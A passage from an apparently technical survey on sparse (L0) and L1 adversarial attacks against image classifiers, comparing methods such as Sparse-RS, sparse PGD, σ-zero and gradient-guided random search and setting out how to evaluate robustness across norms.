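(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The search takes about 20 steps to find the first helpful pixel and about 45 to find the tenth, because by then fewer helpful pixels remain outside the set and a random removal is more likely to pick one already in it. The average waits for all ten add up to about 300 steps.

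An attack that accepts every step can lose a helpful pixel as easily as it gained it. If its gradients carry no information about which pixels are helpful, each set it tries succeeds with probability at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to choose ten pixels from 20. That is about one success in 70 million steps.

The assumption that pixels' effects add up is fairly accurate, although real pixels do not all contribute equally. Across 17 networks, the paper compared the effect of swapping two pixels with the sum of the effects of adding one and removing the other, and found correlations between 0.95 and 1.00. It also tested the acceptance rule on its own attack, which uses gradients to help choose swaps. When that attack accepted every swap, the share of images that survived rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

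Croce and colleagues proved a related result for a linear classifier with d yes-or-no inputs. The average number of single swaps needed to find k changes that are all among the m most harmful ones is less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

For an ImageNet image (d = 150,528 colour values) with k = 150 and m = 15,000, this is fewer than 10,700 queries. Measuring every weight separately would take about 150,000. The search needs fewer queries because any 150 of the 15,000 most harmful changes will do, rather than only the 150 most harmful.

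Neither argument rules out the search getting stuck. On a real network, it can reach a set that no small swap improves, even though a completely different set would fool the model.

### The ImageNet comparison

Croce and colleagues used two ordinarily trained ImageNet networks to compare attacks limited to 50 changes per image. The table gives the robust error, the share of all test images that the network misclassified after the attack.

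| Attack | Unit of the budget | Uses gradients | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | pixels | no | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD0 | pixels | yes | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | pixels | no | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | colour values | no | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| PDPGD | colour values | yes | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| CornerSearch | colour values | no | 76.0% | 62.0% |
| SparseFool | colour values | yes | 43.6% | 42.0% |
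| EAD | colour values | yes | 39.8% | 35.6% |

Sparse-RS had a limit of 10,000 queries, while CornerSearch used 600,000 and ran on only 100 images instead of 500. Robust error understates the gaps between the attacks because it includes images that the network misclassified before the attack. Going by the published success rates, these were nearly a quarter of the images, so EAD fooled VGG-16 on only about a fifth of the rest. EAD and SparseFool both minimise L1 size, and these results show how poorly such attacks can measure L0 robustness.

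With a budget of 150 pixels, or 0.3% of the image, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image that the networks classified correctly. It needed an average of 171 queries on VGG-16 and 359 on ResNet-50, with medians of 25 and 49. A few difficult images account for most of each average.

Gradient attacks sometimes outperformed Sparse-RS. When targeted attacks on ResNet-50 could change up to 150 colour values, PDPGD succeeded on 94.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

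An attack without gradients can also be useful to an evaluator who has full access to the model. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run an optimisation procedure for every prediction, which makes their gradients impractical to compute. With up to 12 pixels changed, their robust errors under the Pointwise Attack were 31% and 23%. Sparse-RS raised these to 55% and 51% on 100 test images, so the models were much less robust than the Pointwise Attack had suggested.

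### Patches and frames

An adversarial patch is a small connected area, usually a square, that the attacker can repaint freely. Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for this threat model, searches for the patch's content and position. It tries four times to paint a random square inside the patch, then tries once to move the patch, and keeps only changes that lower the loss. With 10,000 queries, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels succeeded on 87.8% of images on VGG-16 and 79.5% on ResNet-50, compared with 98.3% and 82.2% for a white-box attack. Changing 50 scattered pixels succeeded more often than this 400-pixel patch, at 97.6% and 94.6%. Patch-RS can also look for a universal patch, a single patch meant to make the network assign one chosen label to many different images. Universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels succeeded 70.8% of the time on VGG-16, whereas patches made on another network succeeded at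 most 3.3% of the time on VGG-16.

An adversarial frame changes only the pixels along the border of an image. Their positions are fixed, so the search only has to find their colours. Frame-RS repaints the part of the frame that overlaps a randomly placed square, then moves on to single pixels and finally to single colour channels. A frame two pixels wide contains 1,776 pixels of an ImageNet image, about 3.5% of the total. With 10,000 queries, Frame-RS succeeded on 90.2% of images on VGG-16 and 94.0% on ResNet-50, while a white-box attack succeeded on all of them.

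### Later black-box attacks

Sparse-RS isn't designed to hide its changes. In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li (2023) tried to fool the model while also keeping the perturbation small. Their attack, SA-MOO, can change each colour value by −1, 0 or 1. It ranks images that fool the model above those that don't. If two images both fool the model, it ranks the one with the smaller L2 perturbation higher, and if neither does, it ranks the one with the lower loss higher.

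On an undefended ImageNet ResNet with 5,000 queries, SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% of images and changed 131 pixels on average. Sparse-RS succeeded on 96.9% and changed 134 pixels, but Williams and Li had modified it to use SA-MOO's preference rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SA-MOO is better than the original Sparse-RS at fooling a model within a fixed budget. SA-MOO also combines pixels from two candidate images, but removing this step didn't change its performance.

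The reported L2 sizes, 38.9 for SA-MOO and 59.1 for its rival, also need caution because they cannot be ordinary L2 sizes on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing 150 pixels by at most 1 in each of three channels gives at most √450, or about 21.2.

BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses a Bayesian search to decide which pixels to change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls it the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks, and tests defences against it on CIFAR-10 with 10 and 30 pixels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses BruSLeAttack as its sparse baseline. The GreedyPixel attack ranks pixels at the start using gradients from a substitute model, then sets them one at a time in that order.

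*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that GreedyPixel did poorly under a strict pixel limit, even with the target model's own gradients. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 48% to 69% under GreedyPixel, compared with 15% to 30% under PGD0 and 6% to 18% under Sparse-RS. The test kept only the first 20 pixels on GreedyPixel's list, so the attack could not replace a bad early choice.

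Some black-box attackers see only the predicted label. They can't use Sparse-RS's acceptance rule because they can't tell whether a failed change brought them closer to success. Label-only sparse attacks instead start with an image that already has the wrong label and restore values from the original. The Pointwise Attack does this greedily, while SparseEvo, published in 2022, evolves a population of masks that mark which changes to keep.

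*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to decide how many values to restore at once. Restoring many values together saves queries at first, but later a large group is more likely to include a change that the attack still needs. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change 1% of the colour values (about 31 values, or ten whole pixels), RLGPA succeeded 61% of the time, SparseEvo 25% and the Pointwise Attack never. *SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only sparse attacks to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture.

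### How a weak search overstates robustness

Sparse-RS can make a model look robust by running out of queries. When allowed to change 50 pixels on ResNet-50, it used a median of 150 queries and an average of 1,176. Half of the images the model originally classified correctly were therefore still classified correctly after about 150 queries, but only 5.4% were after all 10,000. The counting example also shows that larger images take more steps to search. If an ImageNet image, which has 50,176 pixels, also had 50 helpful pixels and the attacker still needed ten of them in a set of 20, the search would exceed the usual limit, taking about 15,000 steps instead of 300.

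An evaluator should therefore plot robust accuracy against the number of queries. If the curve is still falling at the end, the query limit was too low, and the evaluator should start again with a higher one. Continuing the old run would give the attack only its smallest swaps, because the swap size shrinks on a schedule set by the planned length of the run. New random starts also help with images on which the search has got stuck. Croce and colleagues used five on the two MNIST classifiers.

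The best settings also depend on the model. For its sparse-AutoAttack evaluations, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used α_init = 0.3 and the margin loss on ordinarily trained models, but 0.8 and cross-entropy on adversarially trained ones. Copying the settings from an undefended network may therefore make a defended one look more robust than it is. A defence that adds randomness to the scores can also look too robust, because the search may reject good swaps and keep bad ones. Evaluators who have the model should also attack its unaltered scores.

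The choice of attack can affect measured robustness even more than the attack's settings. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model trained against L-infinity perturbations by letting attacks change up to 15 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 96.0% under SparseFool and 60.0% under PGD0, but 1.6% under the Pointwise Attack and 0.0% under CornerSearch. The two attacks that used gradients, SparseFool and PGD0, gave large overestimates of the model's robustness, as one would expect from gradient masking.

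Random search can also be the weaker method. On an adversarially trained ImageNet vision transformer with a budget of 100 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a robust accuracy of 34.0% after 10,000 queries of Sparse-RS, but 15.8% under sparse PGD, a newer gradient-based attack. Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse PGD itself, where robust accuracy was 61.4% under Sparse-RS and 80.5% under sparse PGD. An evaluator who can compute gradients should therefore run both kinds of attack.

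## Measuring L0 robustness with gradients and combined attacks

Sparse-RS estimates a pixel's importance only by changing it and querying the model. A single gradient computation estimates the importance of every pixel, but PGD0 uses these estimates poorly because its projection tends to keep the same pixels from step to step. Newer attacks use the gradient more effectively, and the strongest evaluations combine gradients with random search.

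### Sparse PGD

Zhong and Liu built sparse PGD by separating the colours of a perturbation from its positions:

perturbation = p × m

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel, and m is a mask with a 1 for each of the k pixels the attack changes and a 0 for the rest. Only the box limits the colour changes, so the attack updates them as L-infinity PGD would. It moves each value by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result to the box.

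The mask cannot change in small steps because each entry is either 0 or 1. The attack therefore gives each pixel a score that can be any number, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. For example, if the attack may change one pixel and four pixels have scores of 1.2, 1.0, −0.5 and 0.3, the mask selects the first. If the next step raises the second score to 1.3, the mask switches to the second pixel.

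Selecting the top k has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the slope of a sigmoid in its place when computing the gradient of the scores. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

The colour update has two versions. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the k selected pixels get new colours, which makes it better at refining a promising set of pixels. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores, so every pixel's colour keeps improving. It is better at exploring new sets because a pixel that enters the mask later already has a useful colour.

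Many score updates leave the order of the pixels unchanged, so the mask can get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, sparse PGD replaces all the scores with random ones.

Zhong and Liu tested these parts on an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network. Its robust accuracy was 49.4% under PGD0 without restarts. Separating colours from positions weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores then reduced accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random restarts reduced it to 18.1%.

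Sparse PGD can also attack with patches, rows or other shapes if the mask marks the positions of whole shapes. Changing the threat model can reverse the ranking of attacks. On one network that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse PGD, robust accuracy with 20 scattered pixels was about 20 points lower under Sparse-RS than under sparse PGD. With one 5×5-pixel patch, robust accuracy was 56.4% under Sparse-RS and 26.7% under the projected version of sparse PGD.

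### σ-zero and the smallest L0 perturbation

The σ-zero attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a budget. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth function:

smooth count = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this count, a change of 0.03 adds 0.47, and a change of 0.001 adds only 0.001. Large changes therefore count almost fully, and the function still has a gradient that can push small ones towards zero. With d for the number of colour values, the attack minimises

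max(margin, 0) + smooth count / d

The published objective also adds 1 while the model is still correct, which does not affect the gradient. Once the attack has fooled the model, the first term is zero and the gradient only reduces the perturbation's size. If the model becomes correct again, the first term returns. The attack therefore does not need the slow search over c that EAD does.

The smooth count alone does not give sparse results, so after each step the attack also undoes every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the current image fools the model and falls when it does not. On one CIFAR-10 network, *σ-zero* reports a median of 32 changed values out of 3,072 for the full attack and 3,070 without the threshold. A fixed threshold also gave a median of 32, so adjusting it mattered much less than having one.

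On the L1-trained CIFAR-10 network from 2021, FMN needed to change a median of 52 values, the Brendel-Bethge attack 34 and σ-zero 32. σ-zero improved on the Brendel-Bethge attack more in speed than in perturbation size. On an ImageNet transformer, it took about 6 seconds per image instead of 178, and its median perturbation was 23 values instead of 31.

### Scoring a minimum-size attack at a fixed budget

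To evaluate σ-zero at a budget of k, an evaluator counts an image as broken only if the attack finds a successful perturbation with at most k changes. The attack can stop as soon as it finds one. With 1,000 iterations and budgets counted in colour values, σ-zero matched or beat sparse PGD, Sparse-RS and PGD0 in 22 of the 26 comparisons in the paper's main results.

The results are very different when the budget is counted in pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the attacks for 10,000 iterations on nine CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity or L2 adversarial training. With a limit of 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 19% to 37% under σ-zero, but 5% to 14% under sparse-AutoAttack.

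Part of this gap is probably because σ-zero counts changed values rather than changed pixels. It ranks 21 changed values in 21 different pixels above 30 changed values in ten pixels, although only the second perturbation fits the budget. It also ran without a budget in this test, so it could not target perturbations of the right size. On ImageNet, its results were much closer to the best, and it was about as strong as the best single attack on two of the five networks.

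GreedyPixel also has no pixel budget. At each pixel in its ranking, it tries all eight corners of the colour cube and keeps the best colour only if the margin falls. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, *GreedyPixel* reports a success rate of 100%, compared with 98.7% for BruSLeAttack. The comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger at equal sparsity, because BruSLeAttack could change only ten pixels, while GreedyPixel's average of 318 queries was enough to visit about 40.

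### Why sparse-AutoAttack has three members

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of sparse PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Once one attack breaks an image, the later attacks skip it. Zhong and Liu left out the adaptive step size, momentum and DLR loss of the older AutoAttack because these did not help under L0.

The table gives the robust accuracy of six networks under each member, as measured in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Zhong and Liu trained the sAT and sTRADES networks against sparse PGD.

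| Network | Pixels | Projected | Unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity | 20 | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
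| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 28.4% |

Each attack in the combination is the strongest on at least one network and far weaker than the combination on another. Sparse PGD is much weaker than Sparse-RS on sAT and sTRADES, leaving 75% to 84% of images correctly classified, compared with 35% to 61%. On the ImageNet transformer, Sparse-RS is about ten points behind the projected version of Sparse PGD because it selects from 50,176 pixels without using gradients.

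The combined attack takes a lot of compute. If one unit of compute is 10,000 forward passes, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, then 10,000 iterations take three units for either version of sparse PGD and one unit for Sparse-RS. An image that survives all three attacks therefore takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 units.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines whether one attack could replace all three. It treats every L0 attack as a local search with two parts, a way of proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. Sparse PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts every step, while Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts only improvements. The paper's attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines gradient proposals with Sparse-RS's acceptance rule.

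Its design starts from the earlier bound on how far a gradient can misjudge a full pixel change. To derive it, suppose one pixel moves by v, and λ is again the fastest rate at which its gradient can vary. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most λ · t · ‖v‖. The predicted rate of change in the margin is then wrong by at most λ · t · ‖v‖². Adding up these errors from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

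|true change − predicted change| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2 ≤ λC / 2

The last step holds because each of the pixel's C colour channels moves by at most 1. The error can therefore be about as large as the local curvature, which λ measures.

For a pixel outside the current set, the attack predicts the drop in the margin at the best corner of the colour cube. This prediction is the pixel's add score. With x for the pixel's current values and g for the gradient of the margin,

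add score = Σ max(−g(1 − x), g · x), summed over the colour channels

If x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and g = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the best corner raises red to 1 and lowers green and blue to 0, for a predicted drop of 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.43. With λ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so changing this pixel certainly helps. Changing a second pixel with a predicted drop of 0.25 might not help. We also can't be certain that the first pixel is better, because the two predicted drops differ by only 0.18 and would have to differ by more than 0.6.

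Each changed pixel has a drop score, which estimates how much its current colour lowers the margin. The attack is designed to remove pixels with low drop scores.

### Measuring what the gradient predicts

Since λ is unknown in practice, the paper measured the gradient's reliability directly. It paused a test search before steps 100 and 1,000, tried every single-pixel addition and removal, and compared the actual changes in the margin with those the gradient predicted. The tests covered 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks. The table gives the correlations before step 1,000 for the adversarially trained networks, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

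| Measurement | Nine CIFAR-10 networks | sAT and sTRADES | Four ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an addition's effect (correlation) | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Ranking of additions (correlation) | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.24 and −0.17 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Ranking of removals (correlation) | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Best of the eight corner colours chosen | 26% to 36% | 13% and 11% | 15% to 23% |

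A colour chosen at random would be the best one 12.5% of the time, so the gradient is somewhat useful for choosing colours on most networks. On ImageNet, it is much better for identifying pixels to remove than pixels to add. On sAT and sTRADES, it is misleading about which pixels to change, so an attack that uses it to choose them does worse than one that does not.

### Five rules for using the gradient

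The measurements led to five rules.

The attack should accept a change only if the actual margin falls, because the predicted sizes are too unreliable to decide this. The earlier counting example with 50 helpful pixels showed why a search that keeps only improvements can succeed even when the gradients are useless.

**GRS follows the ranking of additions loosely.** It rescales the add scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's rescaled score. The temperature T controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. A pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with z = 0 when T = 4, and 55 times as likely when T = 1.

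The paper proves a bound on what a bad ranking can cost. With μ for the average z among the changes that would help, and Z for the average of exp(z/T) over all changes,

chance of an improvement / chance with random proposals ≥ exp(μ/T) / Z

If the ranking is useless (μ = 0) and the scores follow a bell curve, the ratio is at least 0.97 at T = 4 but could fall to 0.61 at T = 1. Real scores can be much less evenly spread. On three robust ImageNet networks, T = 2 effectively limits the choice to about two pixels, and the prediction often fails for these pixels. In tuning tests on two of these networks, T = 1 left 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

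**GRS follows the ranking of removals more closely here**, using T = 1. On the four robust ImageNet networks, removing a pixel drawn this way lost 35% to 37% less of the progress in the margin than removing one at random. With T = 4, it lost only 13% to 14% less.

GRS sets each new pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient and does not adjust it afterwards. A version that used a quarter of its steps to adjust colours was no stronger, so GRS uses every step for swaps.

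**The search should not propose a pixel twice before the next accepted change.** The gradient stays the same until the image changes, so the search would otherwise keep returning to a few highly ranked pixels. On both tuning networks, using the gradient to choose which pixels to add was about one point worse than choosing them at random without this rule, but better than random with it.

### The GRS algorithm

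For a budget of k pixels, GRS works as follows.

1. Choose k pixels at random, give them random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Compute an add score for every unchanged pixel and a drop score for every changed one.
3. Draw q pixels to add with T = 4 and q pixels to remove with T = 1, leaving out any on the exclusion list. Put all the drawn pixels on that list. If too few pixels are available on either side, clear the list before drawing.
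4. Set the new pixels to their best predicted corners, restore the removed ones, and compute the new margin and gradient.
5. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image and clear the exclusion list. Otherwise, return to the previous image and its gradient.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is below zero or the iterations run out.

The number q starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks on Sparse-RS's schedule. GRS uses the gradient of the margin when the margin is below 0.5 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss otherwise. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so 10,000 steps use three units.

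### Results against sparse-AutoAttack

The paper compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack in 13 CIFAR-10 settings, covering 12 networks, and on 5 ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels. GRS came within one percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it in 17 of the 18 settings, and was significantly stronger in 8. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running all three members of sparse-AutoAttack in full took 527 to 699 seconds.

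| Network | Pixels | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Robust to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity | 20 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

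The L2-trained network in the second row is the only exception among the 18. The older combination is still useful alongside GRS. As the last column shows, running both reduced the transformer's accuracy by another three points. However, a second run of GRS may be a better use of the time. Two runs of an earlier version with different random starts took six units and gave a lower accuracy than sparse-AutoAttack in 11 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings.

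Removing the acceptance rule weakened GRS by the 9 to 29 points mentioned earlier, far more than any other change did. Without the rule, accuracy on sTRADES reached 87.2%, higher than under sparse PGD, which suggests that sparse PGD fails there mainly because it accepts every step. In the earlier version, choosing colours at random weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3.

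The measurements suggest that gradients should not help at all on sTRADES, yet GRS was 3.4 points stronger there than Sparse-RS, which remains unexplained. The bound assumes that gradients vary smoothly, but in many networks they do so only piecewise, so the bound is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting results on a given network. None of the tested networks was trained against GRS itself. Sparse PGD's failure on sAT and sTRADES is a good reason not to rely on GRS alone to evaluate a network trained against it.

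### Running and checking an L0 evaluation

This procedure assumes access to the network's gradients. Without them, an evaluator has to rely on Sparse-RS or another black-box attack.

1. State whether the budget counts pixels or colour values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* gives the usual CIFAR-10 training budget as 360 values, which is the same budget that Zhong and Liu call 120 pixels. The two are not interchangeable, because an attacker with 360 separate values could change 360 pixels.

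2. Tune any attack settings on images that are not part of the final test.

3. Run GRS once with 10,000 steps. As with L1, this may be enough to rule out a weak network.

4. Run sparse-AutoAttack on the images that survive, and count an image as robust only if every attack has failed. Cinà and colleagues also found that no single attack always matched the best result. If the budget is in colour values, use versions of the attacks that count values, and add σ-zero.

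5. Check for gradient masking by comparing Sparse-RS with sparse PGD on the full set of test images. A lead of two or three points for Sparse-RS is common on L-infinity-trained networks, but a lead of 20 to 40 points, as on sTRADES and sAT, means that the gradients are misleading. To check directly, pause a search on a few dozen images, add single pixels, and compare the predicted and real changes in the margin. This takes about 1,000 forward passes for each CIFAR-10 image. If the correlations are negative, give more of the computation to Sparse-RS and consider an attack designed for that network.

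6. Check whether the attacks had enough computation. Start new runs with at least twice as many steps and different random starts, instead of continuing the old ones. On sTRADES, extending the earlier version of GRS from 10,000 to 23,000 steps reduced accuracy from 58.0% to 55.3%, so the usual limit can be too low.

7. Repeat the test at several budgets, and carry successes upwards. A perturbation of ten pixels is also valid at a budget of 20, even if the separate run at 20 failed on that image.

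8. Check the saved images with a separate program, as for L1, but count the changed pixels instead of adding up the changes. Sparse-RS uses only 0 and 1 for the colours it changes, which 8-bit files store exactly. Sparse PGD can use values in between, so its images need rounding before this check.

9. Report the unit of the budget along with the details that an L1 evaluation needs. When comparing two attacks on the same images, also report how many images only one of them broke. On sAT, GRS broke 66 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed and missed 58 that it broke, so the difference of 0.4 points between their accuracies could easily be chance.

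## Comparing one model's robustness across norms

A network's robustness in one norm can be a poor predictor of its robustness in another. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, using the usual budget for each of three norms. The network classified 83.7% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 48.1% under L-infinity attacks, 59.8% under L2 attacks and 7.7% under L1 attacks.

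### L1 robustness by training norm

Other networks trained against L-infinity attacks have the same weakness. The table groups ten of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with L1-AutoAttack in 2021.

| Trained against | Networks | L1 budget 8 | L1 budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3 | 16.0% to 21.1% | 4.9% to 8.3% |
| L2 | 3 | 42.9% to 50.7% | 24.0% to 31.0% |
| Several norms | 3 | 58.2% to 60.6% | 46.5% to 51.9% |
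| L1 | 1 | 70.6% | 60.3% |

The other two, including the gradient-masking network by Xiao and colleagues, were also L-infinity defences. Both had robust accuracy below 17% at a budget of 12.

These networks differ in more than their training norm, so the groups are only a rough guide. Two networks from the same developers, one trained against L2 attacks and the other against L-infinity attacks, allow a closer comparison. At a budget of 12, the L2 network kept 26.9% accuracy and the L-infinity network 4.9%, although their clean accuracies were less than three points apart.

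Tramèr and Boneh tested whether training against one norm protects against the other on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 7.84. The L-infinity-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. The L1-trained network kept 66.2% under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks, but the L-infinity budget was half the usual one. Croce and Hein report that at the usual budgets, neither kind of training gives much protection against the other norm.

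### L0 robustness by training norm

Zhong and Liu ran sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks trained in many different ways. The networks in this table all have the same architecture. The last row uses a separate network for each budget, trained with their sTRADES method.

| Trained against | Clean images | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 87.4% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
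| L2 | 90.6% | 34.5% | 16.6% | 7.2% |
| L1 | 80.7% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| L0 | about 90% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Among the networks trained against other norms, the L1-trained one does best, despite having the lowest clean accuracy. Zhong and Liu attribute this to L1 being close to L0, since L1 attacks produce fairly sparse perturbations. The L1-trained network is still far behind the L0-trained one at 20 pixels. An undefended network keeps 0.5% accuracy at 10 pixels and 0% at 15 and 20.

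The advantage of L2 training over L-infinity training is less reliable. For one pair of networks with the same architecture and training method, the L2-trained network did better with a budget of 10 pixels (30.6% compared with 25.0%), but the L-infinity-trained network did better with 20 (6.7% compared with 4.9%).

Training against L0 attacks does not guarantee L0 robustness either. Two networks trained with the weaker PGD0 attack had only 2.4% and 4.5% accuracy against 20-pixel attacks, less than the L-infinity-trained network in the table. Robustness to scattered pixel changes also carries over only partly to patches. The sTRADES network that had 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels had 26.7% against a single 5×5 patch, while a network trained on such patches had 55.9%.

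### When training in one norm gives nothing in another

On MNIST, L-infinity training gave no protection against L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The last column counts only images that the model still classified correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

| Trained against | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
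| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

L1 and L2 training each gave substantial protection in the other's norm, but almost none against L-infinity attacks.

The L1 column depends on combining several attacks, because the L-infinity-trained network masks its gradients. Under SLIDE alone, the undefended network's accuracy was 13.0% and the L-infinity-trained network's was 66.9%, so L-infinity training would have appeared to help a great deal. Under the Pointwise Attack alone, the figures were 72.1% and 15.0%, so the same training would have appeared to do serious harm.

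When the budget counts pixels, L-infinity training can make an MNIST network easier to fool. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues found that changing 4 pixels in a typical image was enough to fool an L-infinity-trained network, compared with 9 for an undefended one. The threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found in the trained network's first layer probably contributes to this weakness, because any pixel above about 0.3 triggers a few strong filters that override the rest of the layer's response. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold, but an L0 attacker can do so with every pixel it changes.

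### What the trade-off theorem assumes

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In the artificial data it uses, the L1 attacker can reverse the one strong feature, and the L-infinity attacker can reverse all the weak ones.

The proof needs only two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a classifier answers +1 when the strong feature comes from label +1 and the weak features come from label −1. Let b be the chance that it answers +1 when the sources are the other way round. Then

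accuracy under the L-infinity attack = (1 + a − b) / 2

accuracy under the L1 attack = (1 + b − a) / 2

The two accuracies add up to exactly 1 for any classifier, so one that is right 90% of the time under one attack is right only 10% of the time under the other. Stronger attacks could only lower these accuracies.

This argument assumes that the two labels are equally common, that the strong and weak features are independent given the label, and that no box constraint limits the feature values. It also assumes that each budget is large enough to reverse its features completely, which takes an L1 budget of 2 and an L-infinity budget of twice the weak features' average lean. With smaller budgets, the attacked inputs for the two labels no longer look identical, and a classifier may do better.

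On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the measured conflict between the two norms is much milder. At the same budgets as before, a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against both norms had 65.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 62.5% under L1 attacks. These add up to about 128%, well above the theorem's limit of 100% for the artificial data. Compared with networks trained against a single norm, its accuracy was about five points lower under L-infinity attacks and four points lower under L1 attacks.

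The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, such as L1.5 and L3, but not to L2, which is its own dual. This fits the MNIST results, where L2 training also worked well against L1 attacks, but it does not explain why L2 training gave almost no robustness to L-infinity attacks.

### What robustness to both L1 and L-infinity implies

If a classifier resists both L1 and L-infinity attacks, it also resists attacks in the norms between them. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated by how much in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. Their result is consistent with the trade-off theorem, which shows that on some data no classifier can resist both.

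Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has guarantees for an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A perturbation that escapes both guarantees must change at least one value by more than 8/255 and have a total size above 12. Its L2 size is smallest when one value moves by just over 8/255 and the other 3,071 values share the rest of the total equally:

√((8/255)² + (12 − 8/255)² / 3,071) ≈ 0.218

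The two guarantees therefore cover every L2 perturbation up to 0.218, which is less than half the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

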